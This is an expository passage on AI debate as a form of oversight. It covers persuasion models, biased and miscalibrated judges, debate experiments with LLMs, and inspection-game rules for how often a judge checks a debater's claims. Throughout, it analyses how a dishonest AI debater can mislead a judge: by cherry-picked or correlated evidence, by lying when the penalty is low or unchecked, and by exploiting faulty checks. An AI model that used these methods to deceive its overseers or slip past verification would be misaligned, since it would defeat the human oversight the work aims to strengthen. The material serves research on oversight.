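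Suppose Alice is equally likely to be right or wrong. When she is right, 90% of her claims are true, and when she is wrong, only half are. If the judge picks one of her claims at random and finds it true, the chance that she is right rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If the judge checks five claims this way and finds them all true, the chance is 95%.

Now suppose Alice draws the judge's attention to five claims that she could make whether she was right or wrong, such as the undisputed date of a treaty. The judge checks all five and finds them true. A judge who treats them as a random sample is again 95% sure that she is right, but the correct figure is still 50%. Every extra check of this kind makes the judge more confident without making them more accurate.

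Selection can also make relevant evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose there are ten studies, and each supports Alice with a probability of 60% if she is right and 40% if she is wrong. If three studies chosen at random all support her, a judge who started at 50% should become 77% sure she is right. If Alice picked the three herself, the judge learns only that at least three of the ten support her, which is true 99% of the time when she is right and 83% of the time when she is wrong. The judge should then be only 54% sure. A judge who wrongly suspected Alice of picking the studies would make the opposite mistake, ending up 54% sure when the evidence justified 77%.

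### Reports that share a source

A judge can also count the same evidence more than once. If Alice cites three articles that all repeat one press release, they are worth no more than the press release. Someone with correlation neglect treats them as three independent sources. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, give a formula for this judge's belief. Let *p*(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and μᵢ(ω) the probability that the judge would give it after seeing report *i* alone. After *m* reports, the judge's belief is proportional to

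$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i(\omega)}{p(\omega)^{m-1}} .$$

Suppose one press release should raise the judge's belief from 50% to 60%. A judge who counts each copy of it as independent evidence would reach 77% after three copies and 98% after ten.

A sender can exploit this judge by copying reports, but other methods work better. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and a malicious sender wants the judge to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one. The judge knows how accurate each report is but assumes that the reports are independent. With a single report, the sender can succeed at most a third of the time. Sending two copies of a less accurate report raises the rate to 41%, but more copies can't raise it above 50%, because any report that the judge would believe has to favour the right answer more often than the wrong one.

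With three reports that sometimes disagree, the sender misleads the judge half the time. All three reports are right half the time, and only one is right the other half. Each report is therefore right two-thirds of the time, exactly as the judge believes. When the reports split two to one, the judge sides with the majority and is always wrong. A judge who knew how the sender had arranged the reports would side with the minority whenever they split, and would never be wrong.

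With ten reports that are each right 60% of the time, the sender can fool the judge two-thirds of the time. The sender does this by making all ten reports right a third of the time, and six wrong and four right the rest of the time. Levy and colleagues prove that with enough reports, the sender can lead the judge to almost any belief in any state, with a probability approaching 1. They describe this as a worst case, because the sender can commit to the whole scheme and the judge never suspects that the reports are connected.

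An opponent could warn the judge that Alice's sources share an origin, but competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models two political campaigns competing for voters with correlation neglect. In the model, this competition makes voters at the extremes more polarised.

### Judges who give evidence the wrong weight

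Judges may also react too strongly or too weakly to evidence that they have understood correctly. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study judges whose belief is always a fixed function *D* of the correct posterior ν. A conservative judge, for example, moves only part of the way from the prior μ₀:

$$D(\nu)=\chi\mu_0+(1-\chi)\nu .$$

Another common rule, which David Grether proposed in 1980, raises the prior odds to the power α and the strength of the evidence to the power β. A judge with α below 1 neglects the base rate, and one with β above 1 overreacts to evidence. De Clippel and Zhang show that the sender can still find the best signal by stretching a string over a graph adjusted for *D*.

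In the prosecutor's trial, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if their estimate reaches 0.5. The table shows the results when the prosecutor designs the best investigation for each kind of judge.

| Judge | True chance of guilt after a "guilty" result | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 0.5) | 40% | 76% | 54% |
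| Conservative (χ = 0.5) | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| Very conservative (χ = 0.8) | no result is enough to convict | 0% | 70% |

The first three judges believe that a defendant they convict has a 50% chance of being guilty. The judge who neglects the base rate is overconfident and would do better to acquit everyone without listening. A judge who treats two copies of one report as independent does just as badly, because counting evidence twice has the same effect here as neglecting half of the base rate.

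The conservative judge is underconfident but makes fewer mistakes than the Bayesian one, because the prosecutor has to produce better evidence to get a conviction. But once χ exceeds 5/7, even perfect proof of guilt leaves the judge's belief in guilt below 50%, so the judge acquits the guilty. The benefit also depends on the prosecutor responding to the judge's caution, since a conservative judge faced with the original investigation would convict nobody.

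Similarly, De Clippel and Zhang find in a model of shopping that a customer with a mild prejudice against a product can make better purchases than a rational one, because the firm can recommend the product only when it is a good match. They also prove that, for any two belief-updating rules in a large class that includes Bayes' rule, which one the sender prefers depends on the sender's goals.

Such biases can build up when a debate has several turns. The very conservative judge is only 44% sure after one conclusive proof of guilt, but a second proof later in the trial makes the judge 55% sure, which is enough to convict. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses this kind of judge to explain why releasing information in stages can be more persuasive than releasing it all at once. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that a second step also helps the sender when the receiver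 neglects the base rate, but hurts the sender when the receiver gives the prior too much weight under Grether's rule.

Even a turn with no evidence can change these judges' beliefs. If α is 0.5, an empty turn raises the judge's belief from 30% to 40%, and a second raises it to 45%, because each update gives the base rate less weight. If α is 1.5, an empty turn lowers the belief from 30% to 22%. A debater who gains from this drift would want a longer debate even with no evidence left to present.

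Receivers in laboratory experiments tend to react too little to messages. In preliminary results from 384 subjects, Fréchette and colleagues measured the correlation between the colour of a ball and the receiver's guess. When senders could lie but had to follow an announced rule, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for a receiver who made the best use of the messages. The label on a message also affected receivers more than it should have. At the same true probability that the ball was red, they were 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red if the message was labelled "blue".

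### Misjudging the debaters

A judge who is wrong about how often Alice tends to be right carries that mistake into every debate. De Clippel and Zhang treat this as a case of having the wrong prior. The judge's odds are then the correct odds multiplied by a constant:

$$\text{judge's odds}=\text{correct odds}\times\frac{\text{judge's prior odds}}{\text{correct prior odds}} .$$

Suppose the judge thinks that Alice is the stronger model and is right 80% of the time, when she is really right half the time. Whatever the evidence, the judge's odds that she is right will be 4 times what they should be. Evidence that should leave the judge 50% sure of her leaves them 80% sure, and evidence that should leave them 20% sure leaves them 50% sure.

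The judge may also misjudge how good Bob is at finding mistakes. Suppose 70% of Alice's arguments are sound and Bob never objects to a sound one. If he catches a share *s* of the unsound ones, his silence means that Alice is right with probability

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3(1-s)} .$$

A judge who thinks that Bob catches 90% of bad arguments will be 96% sure of Alice's argument when Bob is silent. If Bob really catches only half, the judge should be 82% sure. A judge who thinks Bob catches half when he catches 90% is underconfident by the same amount. Overconfidence is especially likely with obfuscated arguments, because Bob's record on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of his ability to find obfuscated ones.

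### Too little and too much suspicion

Silence can lead a judge to guess too high or too low. In the earlier example of an AI model that could show or withhold ten test results, a judge who always guessed 5.5 passes for a silent model would overestimate such models by 2.5 passes on average.

Now suppose that half of all models could not run the tests, but the judge thinks every model has a record. The judge takes silence to mean a single pass, so every model with 2 or more passes shows its record. Most silent models have no record, and the true average for all silent models is 5.1 passes. The judge rejects programs that are nearly as good as average because their authors can't prove it. A person with no paperwork, or an honest debater who ran out of words, could suffer in the same way.

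In experiments, the usual mistake is too little suspicion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew, and found that they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were closely tied to how much they withheld. A judge in an AI debate may get little feedback, because people would use debate mainly for questions whose answers they can't easily find out.

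A faulty check can make a judge too doubtful. Suppose 90% of a debater's claims are true, and the check rejects every false claim but also one true claim in ten. A rejected claim then has a 47% chance of being true, but a judge who thinks the check is never wrong will be certain it is false. The problem is worse for a more honest debater. If 98% of the claims are true, 83% of the rejections are mistakes.

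### When a few checks made verdicts worse

An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested how an AI judge uses a small verification budget. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unsolved problems. It then wrote 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. A reader had to combine several facts to answer questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy.

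Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both could read the description. Three debates on each question produced 318 transcripts. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge saw only the transcript, but could ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

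| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With two queries, the larger judge made about 30 mistakes in 318 debates, compared with six when it had none. Every budget used the same transcripts, so the debaters could not have adapted to the checks. The extra mistakes must have come from the oracle's errors and from what the judge inferred from its answers. A Bayesian judge who knew how reliable the oracle was would have done no worse, on average, than with no queries, because it could have ignored the answers.

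The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two main causes of the errors. One, seen in about 60% of the larger judge's cases, was that the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle rejected it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no".

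In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. The treaty date example shows the same mistake. The dishonest debater may not have planned this, since the judge chose what to check.

The larger judge's mistakes also show how much weight it must have given to the oracle. Without queries, it was right in 312 of 318 debates, or odds of 52 to 1. The experiment didn't measure the oracle's error rate, but if the oracle wrongly rejected 5% of the honest debater's claims, for example, a "no" would be at most 20 times as likely for a dishonest debater as for an honest one, even if it rejected every claim by a dishonest debater. After a "no" to the honest debater, a judge with average confidence in the honest side should then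 still favour it by 2.6 to 1.

With 20 queries, the larger judge made no mistakes, but the test covered only 39 transcripts. A judge with the original error rate of 1.9% would have almost an even chance of doing the same, so the result is encouraging but isn't enough to show that 20 queries are better than none. The smaller judge ran out of room for text when it tried to ask that many questions.

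The experiment has other limits. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checking, so checks could raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points but could lower it much more. The smaller judge's increase from no queries to one amounts to about nine debates, which could be chance. The experimenter recorded only verdicts, which don't directly show whether the judges became overconfident. The models were also well behind the best available in 2026. A better oracle might remove many of the failures, but the smaller judge's main failure occurred even when the oracle answered correctly.

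### People who start with a view

Two experiments with human judges measured confidence as well as accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, questioned AI advisers for three rounds, and then gave both again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, one copy acted as a consultant and argued for the truth about half the time.

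Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant for them.

A lone consultant could talk judges out of correct answers. When a consultant argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only 49% were still right at the end. Debate reduces this risk. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When they were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised their confidence by 20 points and debate by 10.

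Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, scored as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate was clearly better than consultancy, with a score of 0.231 against 0.335, but judges were still poorly calibrated after debate. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident with both methods, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

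*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured people's accuracy and confidence before and after debate or consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or consultant. Its 507 human judgments covered less familiar topics, such as mirror life and 3D-printed organs, on which about half of the participants began with a false general belief. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 points to 25. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68 but raised accuracy by more, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 10.

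These gaps measure calibration only roughly, because judges rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" instead of giving a probability. The most confident judges were still more accurate than the rest, though less accurate than they thought. In the debates, 75% of judgments were correct among people who reported a confidence of at least 85, compared with 61% overall.

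Debate moved about 21% of judges from a wrong answer to the right one and 4% the other way. With a consultant, about as many judges moved in each direction. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, although this was not statistically significant on its own. Even after hearing both sides, they were wrong more often than right, as a conservative judge with a bad prior would be.

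### AI judges with beliefs of their own

AI judges show less consistent gains. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as the human judges. When the researchers gave it personas that matched the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5%, or 77.3% if the debaters didn't know the persona. Every type of AI judge reached better verdicts after debate than after consultancy.

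The study of unfamiliar topics found no such pattern. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them less new information than it gave a person.

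The researchers also instructed AI judges to begin with either true or false general beliefs. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false one. Debate moved its answers further toward the belief it started with. This doesn't happen to every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. The judges' instructions were both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of the resistance to persuasion may reflect how each model balanced those two instructions.

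Adding more AI judges may not help if they share the same mistakes. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, minority judges abandoned right answers 26% of the time and corrected wrong ones 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In effect, these judges treated the majority's opinions as independent evidence, even though they came from copies of the same model with the same assigned belief.

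Panels that mixed models and personas did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority who were wrong changed their answers more often than those who were right. The experiment varied models and personas together, so it can't show which mattered.

When AI judges make mistakes, they are more often too trusting than too doubtful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* sorted judges' errors across 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the errors came from approving a wrong answer. A pair of weaker models made the two kinds of error about equally often.

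A weak judge who hears a critique but no reply may become too doubtful instead. Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that could not solve the mathematics problems and found that Bob swayed it easily. When it heard only Alice's solution and Bob's critique, its verdicts were much less reliable than a normal judge's. When Alice could also reply, models trained with the weak judge were nearly as accurate as models trained with the normal judge and no reply.

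## What rule of checking a judge should commit to

Checks can keep debaters honest without ever exposing a lie. If a debater expects the judge to check her claims, she may make only true ones, and every check will confirm them. A judge who notices this will be tempted to stop, because the checks take effort and never change a verdict. But once the judge stops, the debater can benefit from lying. The judge would do better to fix a rate of checking in advance and keep to it even when the checks seem pointless.

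### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, and tax audits are the usual example. Suppose Alice reports how many tests her program passed. If her report is accurate, her payoff is 0. If she exaggerates, she gains 1 when the judge accepts the report unchecked and loses *L* when the judge checks it. The judge loses 1 by accepting an exaggerated report and *c* by making a check, where *c* is less than 1. Checks are always accurate.

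As in Agarwal and colleagues' auditing game, both sides randomize in the only equilibrium. Alice exaggerates with probability *c*, which leaves the judge indifferent between checking and not checking. The judge checks with probability 1/(1 + *L*), which makes Alice's expected gain from exaggerating zero.

If *c* is 0.1 and *L* is 9, Alice exaggerates 10% of her reports and the judge checks 10% of all her reports. The judge loses 0.1 per report on average. A judge who could commit to checking slightly more than 10% would lose only about 0.01 per report, because Alice would stop exaggerating.

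Harsher penalties help only a judge who can commit to a checking rule. Suppose the penalty *L* rises to 99. Without commitment, the judge checks 1% of reports, Alice still exaggerates 10% of them, and the judge still loses 0.1. With commitment, the loss falls to about 0.001.

A judge is tempted to stop checking because stopping saves effort. A judge with a fixed number of free checks doesn't face this temptation, because an unused check is worth nothing. A judge can therefore commit by paying for the checks before the debates begin, or by having a program make them automatically.

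The debaters also have to know the rule. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player observes the first move with even slight noise. If Alice expects a checking rate of 10% and sees a noisy figure of 8%, she will put the difference down to noise. The judge could then check less without changing Alice's behavior, and so has no reason to keep the rate up. A model in training may see only the checks themselves, not the rate. If the rate is 1% and the model tells 100 lies, there is a 37% chance that none of them is checked.

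### How often to check

A false claim wins Alice 1 with probability 1 − *q* and loses her *L* with probability *q*, where *q* is the chance that the judge checks it. Lying doesn't pay when

$$(1-q)-qL\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ge\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

The judge has to check half of all claims if *L* is 1, and a tenth if *L* is 9. If checks expose only a share *d* of the lies they are used on, the judge has to check 1/*d* times as many claims. For example, if *L* is 9 and checks miss half of the lies, the judge has to check 20% of claims. If *L* is 1 and checks miss more than half, even checking every claim is not enough.

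The rate *q* is the chance that the judge checks the particular claim that is false, which may be very small in a long argument. If one step in forty is wrong and the judge checks one step at random, *q* is 1/40, so the penalty for a lie must be at least 39 times the gain from winning.

When an argument is short, a moderate penalty is enough to deter false claims. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, describe a prize of $1 for agents who hold two documents. Each agent can show only one, so the principal asks for one of the two at random and imposes a $10 fine on anyone who can't produce it. An agent with a single document would win $1 half the time and pay $10 the other half, an average loss of $4.50, so only agents with both documents claim the prize.

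The same method removes the errors from the two-step argument in the single-debater model. No rule with one check could bring the judge's error there below 9%, but that was when the worst outcome for a liar was losing the debate. If Alice loses as much from a failed check as she gains from a win, *L* is 1, and the judge can make her concede whenever one of the steps is wrong by tossing a coin to choose which step to check.

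### Debaters with nothing to lose

In the audit condition, *L* is how much less Alice gets when the judge exposes her lie than she would have got by telling the truth. A taxpayer who reports honestly keeps most of the money, so a fine leaves a liar worse off than an honest person. But if Alice is on the wrong side of the debate, she loses whether she argues honestly or a check exposes her lie. *L* is then 0, and the condition requires the judge to check everything.

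If there is no penalty for being caught lying, random checks expose some lies but don't prevent any. Suppose Alice is on the wrong side in 1,000 debates, and the judge checks the decisive claim in a share *q* of them, here 10%. If the penalty *L* is 9 or more, she has no reason to lie. If *L* is 0, she lies in every debate, the judge catches 100 lies, and she wins the other 900 debates. The checks then remove only a share *q* of the errors.

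The judge can give Alice something to lose by rewarding her for admitting that she is wrong. Suppose she gets 1 for winning, 0 for losing and *a* for conceding. A lie earns her 1 − *q* on average, so she concedes when *q* is at least 1 − *a*. With *a* at 0.9, checking 10% of claims is enough. But a debater who is right, with only an 80% chance of convincing the judge, will concede too. A reward of 0.9 for conceding also gives a model little incentive to find the right answer, since winning adds only 0.1.

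Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, arrive at a similar compromise for a contest with one prize, where the winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many contestants, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims to be above some threshold, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist. If the penalty takes back 80% of the prize, a weak contestant who lies can expect a fifth of what a strong one gets. Shortlisting one in five weak contestants is then enough to deter the rest from lying, but the prize sometimes goes to a weak contestant.

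### When checks fail honest debaters

Mistaken checks also penalize honest debaters. Suppose the judge checks 10% of claims, *L* is 9, and a check wrongly fails 5% of true claims. An honest debater then fails a check 0.5% of the time, and each failure turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 9, a difference of 10. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.05.

At the lowest rate that prevents lying, *q* × (1 + *L*) equals 1, so this average loss equals the error rate of the checks. Raising the penalty and checking less often leaves the average unchanged but concentrates the loss on fewer debaters. With *L* at 9, one honest debater in 200 loses 10, while with *L* at 99 and a checking rate of 1%, one in 2,000 loses 100.

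The risk grows with the length of the argument. If the judge checks each claim with probability 10%, an honest debater who makes 22 true claims has a 10.4% chance of failing at least one check. With *L* at 9, the expected loss is 1.04, more than a win is worth. The debater would therefore rather say nothing, which lets a dishonest opponent with a short argument win by default.

Checking more often than necessary has a similar effect on claims that a debater believes but can't be sure of. With *L* at 9 and accurate checks, a false claim is worth 0 on average at a 10% checking rate and −4 at a 50% rate. At the higher rate, a debater makes a claim only if it is at least 80% likely to be true. That may suit a judge who wants only well-supported claims, but it also removes claims that are 70% likely to be true and could have been tested by an opponent.

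### When commitment adds nothing

In Glazer and Rubinstein's single-check model, the judge can do as well without commitment as with it. Under their credibility theorem, the judge would choose to follow at least one best rule anyway, given how the debater responds to it. The best rule comes from a linear programme, and the proof constructs the debater's strategy from that programme's dual, a companion problem that attaches a weight to each L.

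In the two-witness example, suppose that there are three versions of events and that the judge tosses a coin to decide which testimony to investigate. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein construct, a lawyer whose witnesses both told version 1 claims with equal probability that the second told version 2 or version 3. Lawyers whose witnesses both told version 2 or both told version 3 mix their lies in a similar way.

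Now suppose the lawyer tells the judge that the first witness told version 1 and the second told version 2. This is true half the time. Both witnesses told version 1 a quarter of the time, and both told version 2 the other quarter. Investigating either witness has the same one-in-four chance of exposing a lie, so the judge is willing to choose between them by tossing a coin. If the investigation confirms the lawyer's report, the chance that the testimonies differ rises to two-thirds, and the judge is willing to release the suspect. The judge therefore follows the rule at every step without having promised to.

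Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when a speaker chooses which evidence to show, every best rule is credible as long as the verdict is yes or no and the number of cases is finite. In their example, a television producer wants a guest with firm views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% can pretend to be either, and 30% have nothing to say. Rejecting everyone is a mistake for the 40% who are hawks or doves. Inviting anyone who expresses a firm view is a mistake only for the 30% who can pretend.

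Without commitment, the producer will keep following this rule only if at most two-thirds of the pretenders choose the same pose. If they divide evenly, a candidate who sounds like a dove is a real dove with probability 4/7. If they all posed as doves, that probability would fall to 2/5, and the producer would start to reject doves. A producer who had committed to the rule would make the same number of mistakes however the pretenders behaved. So commitment can be useful in practice even where the theorem gives it no value, because the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and there may be bad ones too. In Ball and Gao's game, for example, a judge without commitment may gain nothing by listening.

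The result can fail if the judge has a third option, such as answering "undecided". Glazer and Rubinstein give an example that fits a debater who prefers the answer "A" to "B" and "B" to "undecided". The right answer is A 40% of the time and B 60%. The debater can always show a general document, but when the right answer is B, the debater can instead show conclusive proof of B. The judge gains 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for "undecided".

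The judge's best rule is to answer "B" to the proof and "undecided" to the general document, which gives an average payoff of 0.6. But under this rule only debaters with A cases show the general document, so a judge who sees it would want to answer "A" instead. Once debaters expect that, those with B cases show the general document too. Without commitment, the judge's average payoff therefore falls to 0.2.

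Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, shows that commitment has no value if the listener's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's, meaning that each further gain to the speaker helps the listener less or hurts the listener more. This condition always holds when there are only two verdicts. It fails in the example with three. When the right answer is A, the debater prefers "B" to "undecided" and "A" to "B", but the judge's payoff is 0 for "undecided", −1 for "B" and 1 for "A".

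Concavity also holds for many graded verdicts. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares a principal who sets a reward after seeing an agent's evidence with one who commits to a reward policy beforehand. It finds that both reach the same outcome under natural conditions on the evidence. *Mechanisms With Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends this result to a class of problems with several agents, such as a dean choosing which department should get a new post. The principal also gains nothing by randomising in that class.

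All these results require a best rule under which the judge doesn't care how the debater chooses among equally good responses, a condition Ben-Porath and colleagues state in their survey. This condition holds in a yes-or-no debate where the debater always wants a yes, because every best response gives the same chance of a yes and so leaves the judge equally well off.

The survey also shows how much commitment can help when the condition fails. Suppose a model's score is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and 1,000 is twice as likely as any other score. Every model can prove its score except one that scored 1,000. A model does better the higher the number the judge names, while the judge gains only by naming the exact score. A judge without commitment answers "1,000" to silence, because that is always the most likely score of a silent model. Every model therefore stays silent, and the judge is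 right 0.2% of the time. If the judge instead commits to answering "0" to silence, every model that can prove its score does so, and the judge is right 99.8% of the time.

If the judge's loss is the square of the error, commitment adds nothing in the same example. Answering "0" for a model with a score of 1,000 would produce a very large loss, so the judge does better to answer with the average score of the silent models. A judge without commitment would give the same answer.

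Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, proves that a weaker condition is enough when the debater has a finite number of strategies. The judge's payoff must not jump when the judge changes the best rule very slightly. The inspection game does not meet this condition. With *c* at 0.1 and *L* at 9, the judge loses 0.01 at a checking rate of 10% if Alice is honest. If the rate drops to 9.9%, she exaggerates every time, and the loss jumps to 0.91.

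Preusser points out that the existing results also take as given how often the agent has a good case. In training, however, a model can become better or worse at finding right answers in response to how the judge treats it. A judge may therefore want to commit to a strict rule to encourage better work, even if a more lenient rule would suit the work already done.

### Paying to confirm the truth

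Commitment matters again when the judge must spend money, time or effort on each check. Townsend's 1979 model of an insurer who can pay to verify a client's wealth began this line of work, and Mookherjee and Png continued it in 1989. Both models rely on payments between the two sides. A debate judge usually cannot offer payments and can only choose the verdict.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, derive the best rule without payments for a principal with one prize to give and several agents who want it. Each agent knows how much the principal would gain by choosing them, and the principal can check this at a cost of *c* per agent. The best rule names a favoured agent and a threshold. If no other agent claims a value that, minus *c*, is above the threshold, the favoured agent gets the prize and the principal checks no one. Otherwise, the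 principal checks the agent whose claim minus *c* is highest and awards them the prize if the claim is true.

Suppose two models each submit a program whose value to the judge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. To find the threshold, the judge looks for the value *t*\* of the second program at which checking is just worthwhile. In general, *t*\* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[t]=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t,t^*)\big]-c ,$$

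where *t* is the value of the favoured model's program. Here *t*\* is √(2*c*), or 0.4. The judge adopts the first model's program unchecked unless the second model claims more than 0.4.

| Rule | How often the judge checks | Average value after the cost of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher claim | 100% | 0.587 |
| Favour one model, with a threshold of 0.4 | 60% | 0.608 |

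Neither model gains by lying under this rule. If the second model's program is worth less than 0.4, the first model wins whatever it says. Otherwise, the judge always checks the winning claim, so an exaggerated claim can't win. The audit condition requires a checking rate of 100% when a liar has nothing to lose, and this rule meets it while checking only the claims that decide the outcome.

Erlanson and Kleiner's *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2019) gives a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. In their 2020 article on collective decisions, the principal likewise checks a claim when it is decisive.

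The judge has to commit to making these checks because they never expose a lie. If the second model claims 0.9, the judge expects the claim to be true and would rather skip the check and save the 0.08. The condition from the survey fails here too. A model whose program is worth 0.3 is indifferent to lying because it loses either way, but a lie would make the judge carry out a wasted check.

All else equal, the principal should favour an agent who is better on average, less uncertain or harder to check. The favoured agent has an advantage but isn't necessarily the likely winner. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favoured agent gets the prize only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the other agent almost always clears the threshold.

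### Designs for a debate

These results suggest several ways to spend a small verification budget, and a judge can combine them.

| Design | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Default verdict, with checks only on claims that would overturn it | Debaters who stay silent when lying gains them nothing | Imperfect checks give everyone a reason to challenge the default |
| Random choice of what to check | A draw that debaters can't predict | A judge with habits rarely checks some steps |
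| Fixed choice of what to check | Facts that are good evidence on their own | Every step of the argument has to hold |
| One budget for many debates | Few false claims at any one time | Many models lie at once and the checks run short |
| Penalties beyond losing | Accurate checks and a reward to take away | Honest debaters pay for the judge's mistakes |

A developer reviewing code written by AI models could reject every change by default, unless the model that wrote it claims that it is safe and useful, and check every such claim. Suppose 1,000 models each submit one change, and 300 of the changes are good. If only the models with good changes make the claim, the developer makes 300 checks. But if checks miss 5% of bad changes, a model with a bad change has a 5% chance of getting it accepted and loses nothing by trying. All 1,000 models then make the claim, and the developer has to make 1,000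 checks. A penalty for failed claims of just over 5% of the value of a win would stop the models with bad changes from making the claim.

The choice of default also affects how models behave. In the example with two programs, the model favoured by the default wins 58% of the time and the other 42%. Since the judge should favour whichever model is harder to check, both models would gain from making their work harder to check. The judge can avoid creating this incentive by choosing the default on grounds the models can't influence, such as which mistake would do more harm.

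Checking at random works only if the judge's choice really is random. Suppose a judge intends to pick between two steps with equal probability but picks the first 70% of the time. Alice will put her error in the second step, where the judge finds it 30% of the time, and the penalty needed to keep her honest rises from 1 to 2.3 times the value of a win. A program can make the draw after the debaters have made their claims. It can also publish a record of its draws, because nobody can tell from a single debate whether a judge followed a lottery. A fixed rule, such as requiring one fact above a stated threshold, is easier to enforce because anyone can see when the judge breaks it.

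Pooling the budget lets a few checks cover many debates, but under the same budget either honesty or lying can sustain itself. Suppose there are 1,000 debates, Alice has a good case in 300 of them, and she loses by default if she makes no claim. The judge has 100 checks, and *L* is 4, so checking 20% of claims is enough to prevent lying. If Alice makes only the 300 true claims, the judge can check a third of them, and a lie would leave her worse off on average. If she makes the claim in all 1,000 debates, the judge can check only a tenth, and each lie gains her 0.5 on average. When every debater is a copy of one model, a small change in training could move them all from honesty to lying at once.

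The judge can rule out the bad pattern by publishing an order for the debates and checking each claim in that order with probability slightly above 20% until the budget runs out. The debater in the first debate knows that checks remain, so it has no reason to lie. The next debater can work this out, so it is honest too, and so on down the list. The judge then uses only about 60 of the 100 checks. This assumes that each copy cares only about its own debate and can follow the reasoning, or that training leads it to the same behaviour.

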